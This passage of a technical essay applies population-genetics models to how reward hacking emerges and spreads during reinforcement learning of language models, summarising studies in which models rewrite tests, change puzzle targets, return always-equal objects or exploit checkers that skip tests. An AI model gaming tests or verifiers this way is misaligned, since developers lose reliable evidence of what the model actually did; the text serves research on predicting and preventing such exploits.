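They generated about 1,200 programming problems, each with a deliberately flawed checker and a hint about the flaw. One checker skips every test if the submitted code contains a certain string. They then trained the open model GPT-OSS-20b to imitate solutions that used some kinds of exploit, and tested its checkpoints (saved versions of the model) on other kinds. They used this imitation training (supervised fine-tuning) instead of reinforcement learning because it was cheaper and more predictable.

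The researchers call the method reasoning interpolation, and it has three steps. They first fine-tune another copy of the model, the donor, on problems followed by exploit code with no reasoning in between. They then let the donor reason before it answers. Its reasoning often leads to an exploit but should still resemble the original model's reasoning, because the fine-tuning data contained none. Finally, they give the model under study the first few words of the donor's reasoning as a prefix and let it continue from there.

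Starting from these prefixes makes exploits artificially common, so the estimate has to correct for it:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}$$

Here m is the number of attempts, and $E_i$ is 1 if attempt i ends in a successful exploit and 0 otherwise. $P(y_i)$ is the probability that the model being studied writes the prefix $y_i$, and $Q(y_i)$ is the probability that the donor writes it. If the donor is a thousand times more likely than the model being studied to write a prefix, an exploit that follows it counts as a thousandth of an exploit.

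The donor's prefixes did seem more natural for the model than the alternatives. At the first checkpoint, the model gave a five-word prefix from the donor a probability of about one in seven million, and 4.1% of the continuations were exploits. Prefixes from a donor based on a different model, Qwen3-8B, led to exploits almost as often but were trillions of times less probable. Prefixes written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 were also much less probable, and led to exploits only 0.5% of the time.

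Even so, the estimates were far too low early in training. The researchers compared them with the rates they found by sampling without any prefix, usually 64 times per problem:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Rate from direct sampling | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 | about 100,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 | 90,000 times too low |
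| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 5 to 6 times too low |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4 times too high |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | nearly twice too high |

The last two estimates are above 1, which is impossible for a probability, so the method was still noisy even when exploits were common. The directly sampled rate at checkpoint 1 is also uncertain, because it rests on two exploits in roughly 10,000 attempts, but that uncertainty is much too small to explain the gap between the sampled rate and the estimate. At B = 256, the sampled rate implies an exploit rollout about every 13 steps, while the estimate implies one every 1.3 million steps. A developer who relied on the estimate would wrongly conclude that the exploit would never appear.

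The cause was that early exploits arose differently from the donor's. The donor's reasoning usually showed an intention to get around the checker. Of the 56 exploits the researchers examined from checkpoint 15, 62.5% followed reasoning with no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The researchers describe these early exploits as looking accidental, because ordinary reasoning happened to end in code that exploited the checker. By checkpoint 44, only 17% of exploits followed reasoning without such words.

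*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this general problem under-coverage. If the second model rarely produces the most likely routes to an event, those few samples need very large weights. The formula is still correct on average, but most individual estimates are too low and an occasional one is far too high. Angell and colleagues may have avoided the problem with their steered models because a harmful answer to a direct request needs no unusual route. They also had only 10,000 direct samples per request to check their estimates against, which give little information about rates much below one in 10,000.

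The trend in EleutherAI's estimates was more useful than their level. For each kind of exploit, the researchers measured how fast the estimate rose over the first few checkpoints and used this slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever pass 10%. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen exploit that emerged ranks above one that did not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Reasoning interpolation scored 0.90 with data up to about checkpoint 5 and 1.00 with data up to about checkpoint 14. With the longer data, prefixes from the Qwen donor scored 0.82 and those from Claude scored 0.52.

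This was an easy test, as the researchers acknowledge. It covered only 16 cases, and the exploit emerged in six. Eight of the other ten came from models trained on unrelated data, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model that was learning to exploit from models that were not. The method has not yet been shown to identify which exploits will emerge within a single reinforcement learning run.

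### Imitation training can raise the supply

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's responses before starting reinforcement learning. If some of those responses contain exploits, fine-tuning on them can raise p0. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested this with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and can edit both. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, rewriting the test, or changing the target to a number it can reach.

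Without fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. The researchers then collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or nearly 190, were hacks, because o4-mini occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. These hacks passed the filter because it used the same flawed test.

After five passes through this data, the models still hacked at a rate near zero, but within 100 steps of reinforcement learning several had learned to exploit the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached peak hack rates of 80 to 90% during training, although neither had learned to hack without the fine-tuning. Even a rate near zero can supply plenty of exploit rollouts. If each step used 32 prompts with eight rollouts each, as the published settings suggest, a starting hack rate of 0.5% would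 be hard to see on a graph but would produce more than one exploit rollout per step on average.

When the researchers removed the hacks from the data before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning. The examples also seem to have influenced which exploit became dominant. After fine-tuning on data that included the hacks, the 7B model rewrote the test almost every time it hacked. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without fine-tuning, always changed the target instead.

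The researchers also varied the dose by giving three smaller models 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. In all three models, hacking began later with 5% than with the higher doses. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached about 80% hacking at every dose, as expected if the dose changed only the starting share, p0, because under constant selection a smaller starting share delays a sweep without lowering its final level. But at the lowest dose Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, compared with 45 to 52% at the higher doses. In those two models the examples must have changed something besides p0, unless the runs ended too soon.

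### The supply can also grow during reinforcement learning

During training, a model may become able to produce a response that was practically out of reach at the start. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) showed this with honest solutions to an artificial puzzle in which a small model shortens a string of symbols by applying known rules. Solving the harder problems one step at a time would exceed the length limit. On the two hardest groups, the model solved no problem in 1,024 attempts before reinforcement learning, but afterwards it solved some within 16 attempts.

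The researchers could see how this happened because they could check every step. Training first made the model better at single steps. From about iteration 5,000 it increasingly combined several steps into one, and by about iteration 12,500 these combined steps outnumbered the single ones. An exploit with several parts could become more likely in the same way if the parts earn rewards on easier problems before the whole exploit appears. In that case, no measurement of p0 would reveal the later supply.

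In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for changes of this kind before hacking became common. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with incomplete tests and three known loopholes. One of these lets the model return an object that compares as equal to anything.

The researchers call the precursor PRIME, after the paper's title (it has no connection with Prime Intellect), and divide it into three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and explaining how a wrong solution could pass. At each checkpoint, they tested the model on each ability using the same set of solutions. Two other language models graded its replies from 0 to 5.

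The model first passed the researchers' threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, then for predicting the tests at step 47 and for explaining the exploit at step 103. Sustained hacking, which they define as a hacking rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164. A combined score, the share of hacked solutions for which the model did well on all three questions, passed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier.

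The combined score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate could. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, the hacking rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with low scores and 37% for those with high scores. Removing the corresponding directions from the model's activations reduced hacking by 26 percentage points and barely changed accuracy on a separate coding test, which went from 61% to 59%. Ordinary failures increased, so the intervention did not simply turn hacks into correct solutions.

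The score measures how well a model recognizes an exploit in code it is shown, not how often it writes one. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest final score of the models compared (0.82) but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models. A rising score also doesn't necessarily come before the first exploit rollout. In one example that Beigi and colleagues follow through training, the model already submits the false-equality exploit at step 40 but mistakes it for a correct solution. By step 140, it acknowledges that the code does not solve the problem and submits it because the tests will accept it. This fits EleutherAI's finding that exploits look accidental early in training and deliberate later.

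In another experiment, the researchers took the model at about step 180, when it was hacking 40% of the time, and switched to a complete set of tests. Over the next 80 steps, hacking fell to 3%, but the combined score hardly changed. When they restored the flawed tests, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

Part of this speed comes from the starting share, since 3% is a large supply. But if the log-odds rise at a constant rate, the starting share can't explain all of it. Going from 3% to 25% in 22 steps is a rise in log-odds of about 0.11 per step. At that rate, an exploit that took 164 steps to reach 25% would have started at a share of less than one in a hundred million, far too rare to turn up in a run of this length. So the exploit must have grown more slowly the first time.

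## What plays the part of the selection coefficient?

In the genetic examples, a beneficial mutation kept the same 5% advantage whether one individual or a million carried it. But an exploit's growth rate can change during training, as it did in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, where hacking returned faster.

In training, the selection coefficient, s, is the rise in an exploit's log-odds per step. If the exploit share goes from 1% to 2% in ten steps, the log-odds rise by 0.70, so s averages 0.07. Anyone with a record of the exploit share can calculate s afterwards. The coefficient depends on the learning rate, the exploit's advantage and how often the policy samples the exploit.

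### The average effect of one step

The simplest model of training has two kinds of response, exploits and everything else, and one adjustable number z, the log-odds of an exploit. Each rollout changes z by a small amount, proportional to its advantage times the slope of log-probability against z for that kind of response. This slope is 1 − p for an exploit and −p for any other response, where p is the probability of an exploit.

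On average, a fraction p of the rollouts are exploits and 1 − p are not. The expected change in z per step is therefore

$$s = \eta\,\big[p(1-p)A_{\text{exploit}} - (1-p)p\,A_{\text{other}}\big] = \eta\,p(1-p)\,(A_{\text{exploit}} - A_{\text{other}})$$

where the two A's are the mean advantages of each kind of response and η is the learning rate. Rad and colleagues derive the same expression for good and bad answers.

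Here η is the distance that z moves per unit of slope. It differs from the learning rate in a developer's settings, which applies to the model's weights, because the same change in the weights can move the log-odds of one exploit much further than those of another. Many developers also use Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large its recent gradients have been, so doubling all the advantages hardly changes the size of the step. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what raises or lowers s than for calculating its value.

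The factor p is there because a response affects the update only if the policy samples it. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) examines logits, the scores that softmax converts into probabilities, and shows that a sampled response's logit moves in proportion to one minus its probability. This push is almost at its largest when the response is rare, but a rare exploit still has a low average s because most batches do not contain it.

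With B rollouts per step, each rewarded exploit raises the log-odds by about ηA/B, and an average batch contains Bp of them. If one exploit adds 0.02 to the log-odds and B is 256, s is about 0.005 per step when p is 0.1% and about 0.05 when p is 1%. In genetics, the mutation supply and the selection coefficient are independent, but in this model the number of exploit rollouts per step, Bp, determines both the wait for an exploit and how fast its share grows.

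### What the rest of the group earns

Suppose that a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0 and a fraction f of a GRPO group passes. The mean reward is f and the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). As *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows, the advantages then reduce to

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}$$

If an exploit is the only pass in a group of G, then f is 1/G and the exploit's advantage is √(G − 1). This gives the earlier figure of 3.9 for a group of 16 and 7.9 for a group of 64. (*SPPO* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation in its version of the derivation, which gives 3.75 for a group of 16.) If the model never solves a problem honestly, quadrupling the group size with the same total batch therefore roughly doubles the effect of a lone exploit.

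The table shows how honest passes reduce the advantage of one successful exploit in a group of 16.

| Honest passes among the other 15 | Advantage of the exploit | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.88 | −1.13 |
| 14 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 15 | 0 | no failures |

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out that once more than half of the responses pass, GRPO penalizes each failure more heavily than it reinforces each success. Each honest pass gets the same advantage as the exploit, so the exploit gains share only from the failures.

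An exploit may also fail sometimes. Rad and colleagues found that, when a verifier makes random errors, the gap between the mean advantages of two kinds of response equals the difference between their pass rates divided by the standard deviation of the reward. The same algebra applies to exploits. Suppose a rare exploit passes 60% of the time, perhaps because it depends on guessing a file name. On prompts where the model's other responses pass 20% of the time, the gap is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.4, or +1. On prompts where they pass 80% of the time, the gap is −0.5, and training makes the exploit less likely.

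So s measures the exploit's edge over whatever else the model can do on that prompt. This edge can fall during a run even if the exploit and the verifier stay the same. For a rare exploit that always passes, the gap shrinks from 3 to one third as the honest pass rate rises from 10% to 90%. A verifier's overall error rate is a poor substitute for s. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, concludes that the harm from an error depends less on its rate than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it.

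### Selection that strengthens as the exploit spreads

With constant selection, a variant's frequency changes at the rate sp(1 − p). Putting the training formula for s into this expression gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,p^2(1-p)^2\,(A_{\text{exploit}} - A_{\text{other}})$$

A rare exploit's share therefore grows at a rate proportional to the square of that share. If the advantage gap stays the same, the log-odds rise about ten times as fast at a share of 1% as at 0.1%. Biologists call this positive frequency-dependent selection. Warning colours are an example. Predators learn to avoid a common pattern, so a rare pattern protects its carriers less.

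*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) showed that ordinary policy-gradient training with a softmax contains this extra factor of p and the replicator equation does not. In the paper's coin-matching game, the learner wins by choosing the same side as an opponent who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time the opponent switches, training has made tails so unlikely that its probability recovers slowly, even though tails now wins every round. The policy-gradient learner's total shortfall against the best fixed choice grew with the length of the game, while the shortfall of Hedge, an older algorithm, was nearly constant. Hedge raises each option's logit in proportion to the option's reward without multiplying by the option's probability, so selection is constant, as in the genetic formulas.

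The natural gradient, which rescales an update according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities, also yields the replicator equation. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. Whether s is constant therefore depends partly on the training algorithm.

GRPO offsets some of the frequency dependence by dividing by the standard deviation. According to *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), this makes the size of the gradient proportional to √(f(1 − f)) instead of f(1 − f), where f is again the pass rate. If the exploit is the only way to pass, f equals p, and a tenfold rise in the exploit share raises s only about threefold.

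This does not help a very rare exploit. When p is well below 1/G, an exploit is usually alone in its group and its advantage cannot exceed √(G − 1), so s is about ηp√(G − 1), which is again proportional to p. In groups of 16, this applies to shares well below 6%. Honest passes have a similar effect, because the standard deviation depends mostly on them and hardly changes as the exploit spreads. A small starting share would therefore delay a takeover much more than it does under constant selection.

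Frequency dependence could help explain the fast return of hacking in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, where the exploit restarted from 3% instead of a tiny share. But by then the model had also become better at recognizing exploits, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

### When the best-rewarded response loses ground

In this kind of training, an exploit can become rarer even while it earns more than any other response. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers three responses: a hack that always earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt that works on 80% of tasks and so earns 0.8 on average, and a failure that earns nothing. Each has its own logit, and the model leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If the hack starts much rarer than the honest attempt, the policy first learns to make the honest attempt, then switches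 to the hack after enough further training.

The equation that Barzdukas and colleagues derive for this kind of model shows why. Each logit rises at a rate equal to the response's own probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose 90% of the policy's responses are honest, 3% are hacks and 7% are failures. The average reward is 0.75, so hacks earn 0.25 more than average and honest responses only 0.05 more. But honest responses are 30 times as common, so their logit rises six times as fast, at 0.045 compared with 0.0075.

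Because the probabilities must add up to one, part of the honest attempt's gain in probability comes from the hack's share. With η set to 1, the hack's log-odds fall at a rate of about 0.03, whereas under the replicator equation they would rise at about 0.26. Once failures have nearly disappeared, the average reward is close to 0.8 and honest attempts have almost no advantage. At a share of 3%, the hack's log-odds would then rise at about 0.01, so s changes from negative to positive even though all the rewards stay the same.

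Geodesic warns that its toy models do not prove that language models behave this way. Barzdukas and colleagues tested a related idea by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B on two characters, to build a language model that roughly fits the picture of separate competing behaviours. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about half the time.

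Reinforcement learning on the A questions alone raised Alice's share to nearly 100%. Accuracy on the A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the B questions, which were the same apart from the label, fell from 40% to 0%. Training therefore changed which character the model used, much as the equations assume. But both characters started at about 50%, so the result does not show how s behaves when a response is rare.

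### Hack bias and leakage

All of a language model's responses depend on the same weights, so reinforcing one response can make a quite different one more or less likely. Separate logits leave out this effect, but the equation that Moya and colleagues published in September 2026 includes it.

They divide responses into correct ones, hacks (wrong responses that the verifier accepts) and rejected ones. Let a be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and h the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks. For each group, let **g** be the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights makes the group more likely fastest. With sampling noise removed, the log-odds of hacks against correct responses change at the rate

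$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{h}{1-h} = a(1-a)\Big[(\mathbf{g}_{\text{hack}}-\mathbf{g}_{\text{correct}})\cdot(\mathbf{g}_{\text{correct}}-\mathbf{g}_{\text{rejected}}) + h\,\lVert\mathbf{g}_{\text{hack}}-\mathbf{g}_{\text{correct}}\rVert^2\Big]$$

Moya and colleagues call the first term in the brackets correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. For example, if correct programs refer to the tests more often than rejected ones do, and hacks refer to them more often still, reinforcing correct programs would also encourage hacks. Leakage is negative if the change favours correct responses over hacks, which might happen if correct responses contain long reasoning and hacks do not.

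The second term, hack bias, comes from the rewards that hacks earn and is never negative. For given gradients, it is proportional to h, because hacks contribute to the update only as often as they appear among the accepted responses.

As h approaches zero, hack bias disappears but leakage remains. If leakage is negative, hacks lose ground to correct responses until h exceeds the size of the leakage divided by the squared distance between the two gradients. This happens even though the verifier gives both the same reward.

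This comparison is only between hacks and correct responses, whereas s compares an exploit with everything else. The same equations give the value of s for an exploit with a vanishing share, with the learning rate set to 1:

$$s \approx a(1-a)\;\mathbf{g}_{\text{hack}}\cdot(\mathbf{g}_{\text{correct}}-\mathbf{g}_{\text{rejected}})$$

This does not depend on the exploit share. If learning to answer correctly also makes the exploit more likely, the exploit's share can rise before any exploit rollout has earned a reward. In the two-response model, s is practically zero at that point.

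The two measures can have opposite signs. Moya and colleagues give an example in which each of the three groups has its own logit, so the log-odds of hacks against correct responses change at the rate (1 − a)(p_hack − p_correct), where p_hack and p_correct are the groups' shares of all responses. If 30% of responses are correct and 1% are hacks, this rate is −0.20 and hacks fall behind correct responses. But s is about +0.09, because rejected responses are becoming rarer, which increases the shares of both other groups. They note that the example depends on giving each group a separate logit, and that not every neural network will behave this way.

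### Tests of the equation

Moya and colleagues first tested their equation in a contextual bandit, a simplified problem in which the policy picks a response to each prompt from a fixed list. The bandit had eight prompts, each with 16 correct responses, 16 hacks and 16 rejected responses. The verifier initially accepted two thirds of the policy's choices. The researchers varied the initial hacked share, and they varied the leakage by changing the features of the rejected responses.

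| Initial hacked share of accepted responses | Initial leakage | Initial hack bias | Sum | Probability of a correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | rose throughout |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | rose, then fell |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | fell throughout |
| 30% | +1 | 1.2 | +2.2 | rose briefly, then fell |
| 30% | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | rose throughout |

With a leakage of −1, hacks gain on correct responses only if their initial share is above 25%. Of the first three runs, only the one that started below this threshold showed no decline in correctness at any point. The last two rows show that the features of rejected responses can change the outcome even when the hacks and their initial share are the same. When the researchers replaced the policy with a small neural network, starting shares of 10%, 30% and 50% led to the same outcomes as in the first three rows.

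They then trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace six digits with six pairs of digits according to a table of rules. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair but at least one error earlier, so copying the hint was a hack. After fine-tuning the model on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers, they ran GRPO for 20 rounds with 16 responses per round.

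In the runs where 40% of the fine-tuning examples were rejected answers, the acceptance rate on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Hacks rose from 39.1% to 97.2% of all responses, which corresponds to an average s of about 0.20 per round. With 20% rejected examples, hacks rose from 49.2% to 98.3%, and the average s was again about 0.20. The pattern was the same in all five repetitions of the runs with 40% rejected examples.

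These results confirm that an exploit can displace correct answers that earn the same reward. They are weaker evidence about a first exploit rollout, because hacks made up at least 10% of accepted responses at the start of every bandit run and more than half in the language model. Moya and colleagues also did not measure leakage in the language model. The prediction that a rare exploit depends mainly on leakage follows from their equation but remains untested.

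### Exploits that work in many environments

Developers usually train a model in many environments, which are kinds of task with their own prompts and scoring. A fake test function could earn rewards in any programming environment with the same loophole, but an exploit based on an error in one environment's answer key works only in that environment. *Physics of RL*, a toy model published on the forum LessWrong, suggests that how widely a behaviour is rewarded can affect its growth rate.

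The model describes reward-seeking, the habit of reasoning about how to get rewarded before acting, but the same mathematics could apply to an exploit. In each environment, a rollout uses either this reasoning or skills specific to the task. Both approaches earn more reward with practice, and each improves faster the more often the policy uses it. Training that makes reward-seeking more common in one environment also makes it somewhat more common in the others.

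If all environments are alike, the equations are the same as for a single environment, except that the effective growth rates increase with the number of environments. Suppose, for example, that a step in one environment has a tenth of its effect on the log-odds in each of the others. With 50 environments, the log-odds of reward-seeking in each one rise 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as fast as they would without transfer. If the developer divides a fixed batch among the 50 environments, each step is only a fiftieth as large. A behaviour that transfers then grows more slowly than it would in a single environment with the whole batch, but still 5.9 times as fast as one that doesn't transfer.

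Transfer can compensate for a low starting probability. In the model's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to become dominant. The relationship was nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales. The same general pattern held in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed in their starting values and in their similarity to one another.

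The honest alternative can still win if task-specific skills improve quickly enough to remove the advantage of reward-seeking before it spreads. An exploit's advantage under GRPO similarly falls when more honest attempts pass. Task-specific skills may transfer between environments too, in which case adding environments helps both reward-seeking and the honest alternative.

No one has yet tested this model on measured training runs, and the post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. For example, it assumes that the effects of different environments add up, and that getting better at a task without reward-seeking does not improve performance with reward-seeking. A commenter also wanted the model to include how hard each strategy is to learn. The post proposes fine-tuning small language models to seek reward at controlled rates, then training them in one environment and measuring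 how much those rates change in the others.

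## What plays the part of population size, and can an exploit be lost by chance?

Population size determines how much chance affects a variant's frequency. In the Wright–Fisher model, the random change in a frequency p has a variance of p(1 − p)/N per generation. A training step draws a random sample of B rollouts. The resulting drift depends on both B and how far one sample can move the policy, so B alone is not the counterpart of N.

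The table compares three update rules for an exploit with a share of 0.0001 and a batch of 256 rollouts. In the first two rows, every rollout earns the same reward, so only chance changes the share. The last row uses the earlier model with two kinds of response, in which each rewarded exploit adds 0.02 to the exploit's log-odds.

| Update rule | Share after a batch without the exploit | Share after a batch with one exploit |
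|---|---|---|
| Replace the policy with the sample | 0 | 0.0039 |
| Move 1% of the way towards the sample | 0.000099 | 0.000138 |
| Softmax policy gradient | 0.0001 | 0.000102 |

Under full replacement, a single draw either eliminates the exploit or makes it 39 times as common, whereas the same draw changes its share by 2% under a policy gradient.

### Replacing the policy with a sample

Suppose a developer generates M tokens with a model, then fits a new model whose probabilities are the frequencies in that sample. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* proves that, for a model that only records how often each word occurs, this process is exactly the Wright–Fisher model with population size N = M. A word with probability p is missing from the sample with probability $(1-p)^M$. If p is 0.0001, this probability is 97% for a sample of 256 tokens and 37% for a sample of 10,000.

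The loss is permanent only if the new model gives zero probability to anything it has not seen. The paper states this assumption and notes that smoothing, which reserves some probability for unseen events, changes how the loss shows up. In its demonstration on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, a model that predicts each token from the previous two went through ten generations of 120,000 tokens. As rare contexts disappeared, the model relied more on shorter ones, which made the text more generic. A neural network would usually still give a missing response a small probability, because it generalizes from the responses it did see.

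The closest case is a developer who trains a new model on filtered responses from an older one. If responses that use the exploit pass the filter more often than others, each one in the sample is like one copy of a favoured variant, and Haldane's formula applies. Chance can exclude the exploit entirely only if the sample is small. In the Countdown-Code experiment, 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions were hacks, so a sample of that size was virtually certain to include some. A random sample of 250 would have contained none about 5% of the time.

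### Moving part of the way towards the sample

A gentler rule keeps most of the old policy and moves it a fraction α of the way towards the sample. If K of the B rollouts use the exploit, the new share is

$$p' = (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,\frac{K}{B}$$

The variance of this change is α²p(1 − p)/B, which equals the Wright–Fisher variance for a population of

$$N_e = \frac{B}{\alpha^2}$$

With B = 256 and α = 0.01, the effective population size Ne is 2.56 million, 10,000 times the batch size. The fraction α is this rule's learning rate, so halving it quadruples Ne.

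Selection becomes weaker too when α is small, but only in proportion to α. If the exploit has a fitness advantage of a over other responses, its selection coefficient per step is s = αa. Putting Ne and s into Kimura's formula gives the probability that an exploit with an initial share of p0 eventually takes over:

$$u(p_0) = \frac{1-e^{-2aBp_0/\alpha}}{1-e^{-2aB/\alpha}}$$

The next table shows the result for B = 256 and a = 0.1. The values of a and α are illustrative, and no one has measured these probabilities in training runs.

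| Starting share p0 | α = 1 (full replacement) | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 | 4.5% | 37% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 5% | 40% |
| 0.00001 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

Small steps make a rare exploit less likely to be lost by chance because the policy averages over many batches. With α = 0.01, it averages over roughly the last 100 steps, or 25,600 rollouts. An exploit with a share of 0.0001 appears in an average of about 2.6 of those rollouts, and each appearance gives it another chance to establish.

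Mathematicians have studied a version of this rule that uses one draw at a time. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, trace it to mathematical psychology and early research on learning machines. The algorithm chooses between two options according to their current probabilities. If the chosen option earns a reward, the algorithm raises that option's probability by a fraction γ of the gap between it and 1. Otherwise it changes nothing.

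With a constant γ, this algorithm can settle on the worse option. Lamberton and his co-authors proved that, if the better option starts with probability x and the worse one earns a reward with probability r, the chance of this failure is at least

$$(1-x)^{1/(r\gamma)}$$

For x = 0.001, r = 0.5 and γ = 0.01, that is at least 82%. The better option's probability never reaches zero, but every reward for its rival multiplies that probability by 0.99. Unless the algorithm draws the better option early, the probability shrinks too quickly for a later draw to be likely. Over an infinitely long run of this kind, the expected number of draws of the better option is about 0.2.

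The chance of failure approaches zero as γ gets smaller. It is exactly zero if the rival never earns a reward, because then nothing lowers the probability of choosing the better option. By this rule, an exploit would not be lost by chance on problems that the model never solves honestly. Lamberton and colleagues also showed that the algorithm always finds the better option if γ falls as 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of steps taken. If γ falls more slowly, for instance as 1/√n, failure remains possible.

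### Two equations for noise in training

Two papers add Wright–Fisher noise to equations for policy-gradient training. For an exploit against everything else, the version in the appendix of *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* becomes

$$dp = F(p)\,dt + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{B}\,p(1-p)}\;dW$$

F is the mean change and dW is a random increment with variance dt. One unit of time is 1/η steps. The equation comes from an update that adds η times the mean change, plus η times the difference between the sample's frequencies and the policy's probabilities. Its noise is therefore that of partial replacement, with α equal to the learning rate η. (The equation in the paper's main text has 1/B where the appendix has η/B. The two agree only if η is 1, which is full replacement.)

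Rad and colleagues consider a single prompt with G rollouts. In the same notation, with time in steps, their equation is

$$dp = \dot{p}\,dt + \eta\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{G}\,p(1-p)}\;dW$$

where $\dot{p}$ is the mean change and ν is a constant that sets the strength of the noise. They explicitly compare this noise to genetic drift and point out that it is separate from errors by the verifier. It would remain even if every reward were correct.

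Both equations add the noise directly to the probability, but a softmax policy gradient changes the logits, which makes a large difference when the exploit is rare.

### Why the noise shrinks when the exploit is rare

In the two-response model, a rollout uses the exploit with probability p and then changes the log-odds z by about ηA/B, where A is the exploit's advantage. Any other rollout hardly changes z when p is small. Over a batch of B rollouts, the variance of the change in log-odds is therefore

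$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta z) \approx B\,p\left(\frac{\eta A}{B}\right)^2 = \frac{\eta^2A^2p}{B}$$

This has the familiar Wright–Fisher form, with a variance proportional to p. But it is the variance of the log-odds. A small change in z changes the probability by p(1 − p)Δz, or about pΔz for a rare exploit, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta p) \approx p^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta z) = \frac{\eta^2A^2p^3}{B}$$

When the exploit's share p is near zero, the variance is proportional to p³ instead of p. At a share of 0.001, it is a million times smaller than the Wright–Fisher variance with the same η, A and B.

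Matching this variance to the Wright–Fisher formula gives an effective population size (Ne) of about B/(η²A²p²), which grows without limit as the exploit becomes rarer. A rare exploit in this model therefore drifts very little. In genetics, by contrast, Ne does not depend on how rare a variant is, and chance matters most when there are only a few copies.

Under a policy gradient, each reward multiplies the exploit's odds by a fixed factor, however rare the exploit is. If one rewarded exploit adds 0.02 to the log-odds, 50 of them raise the odds by a factor of 2.7. Over a period in which 50 exploits appear on average, the actual number typically differs from 50 by about 7, or 14%. Under partial replacement with α = 0.01, by contrast, one exploit rollout makes a response with a share of one in a million about 40 times as common. A policy gradient produces no comparable jump, and it also lacks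 the balancing loss that occurs under partial replacement when a batch contains no exploit. Haldane's 2s is therefore not the probability that an exploit survives policy-gradient training.

The p³ result covers only the chance variation in whether the exploit itself appears. With three or more kinds of response, or with shared weights, chance variation in which honest answers and failures appear can also change the exploit's log-odds. This noise in the log-odds does not shrink as the exploit becomes rarer, so it gives Δp a variance proportional to p². It resembles Kimura's case of an advantage that varies at random between generations, since a good or bad batch affects the exploit's whole share at once. Ne still grows as p falls, but only in proportion to 1/p.

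The natural gradient restores the Wright–Fisher form because, in the two-response model, it divides the change in log-odds by p(1 − p), which cancels the factor from the softmax. The equation in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* therefore fits partial replacement or a natural gradient. Rad and colleagues' equation combines the mean change from an ordinary policy gradient with noise of the form a natural gradient would produce. The discrepancy is modest when the exploit is common, with the two variances differing by a factor of 16 at a share of one half.

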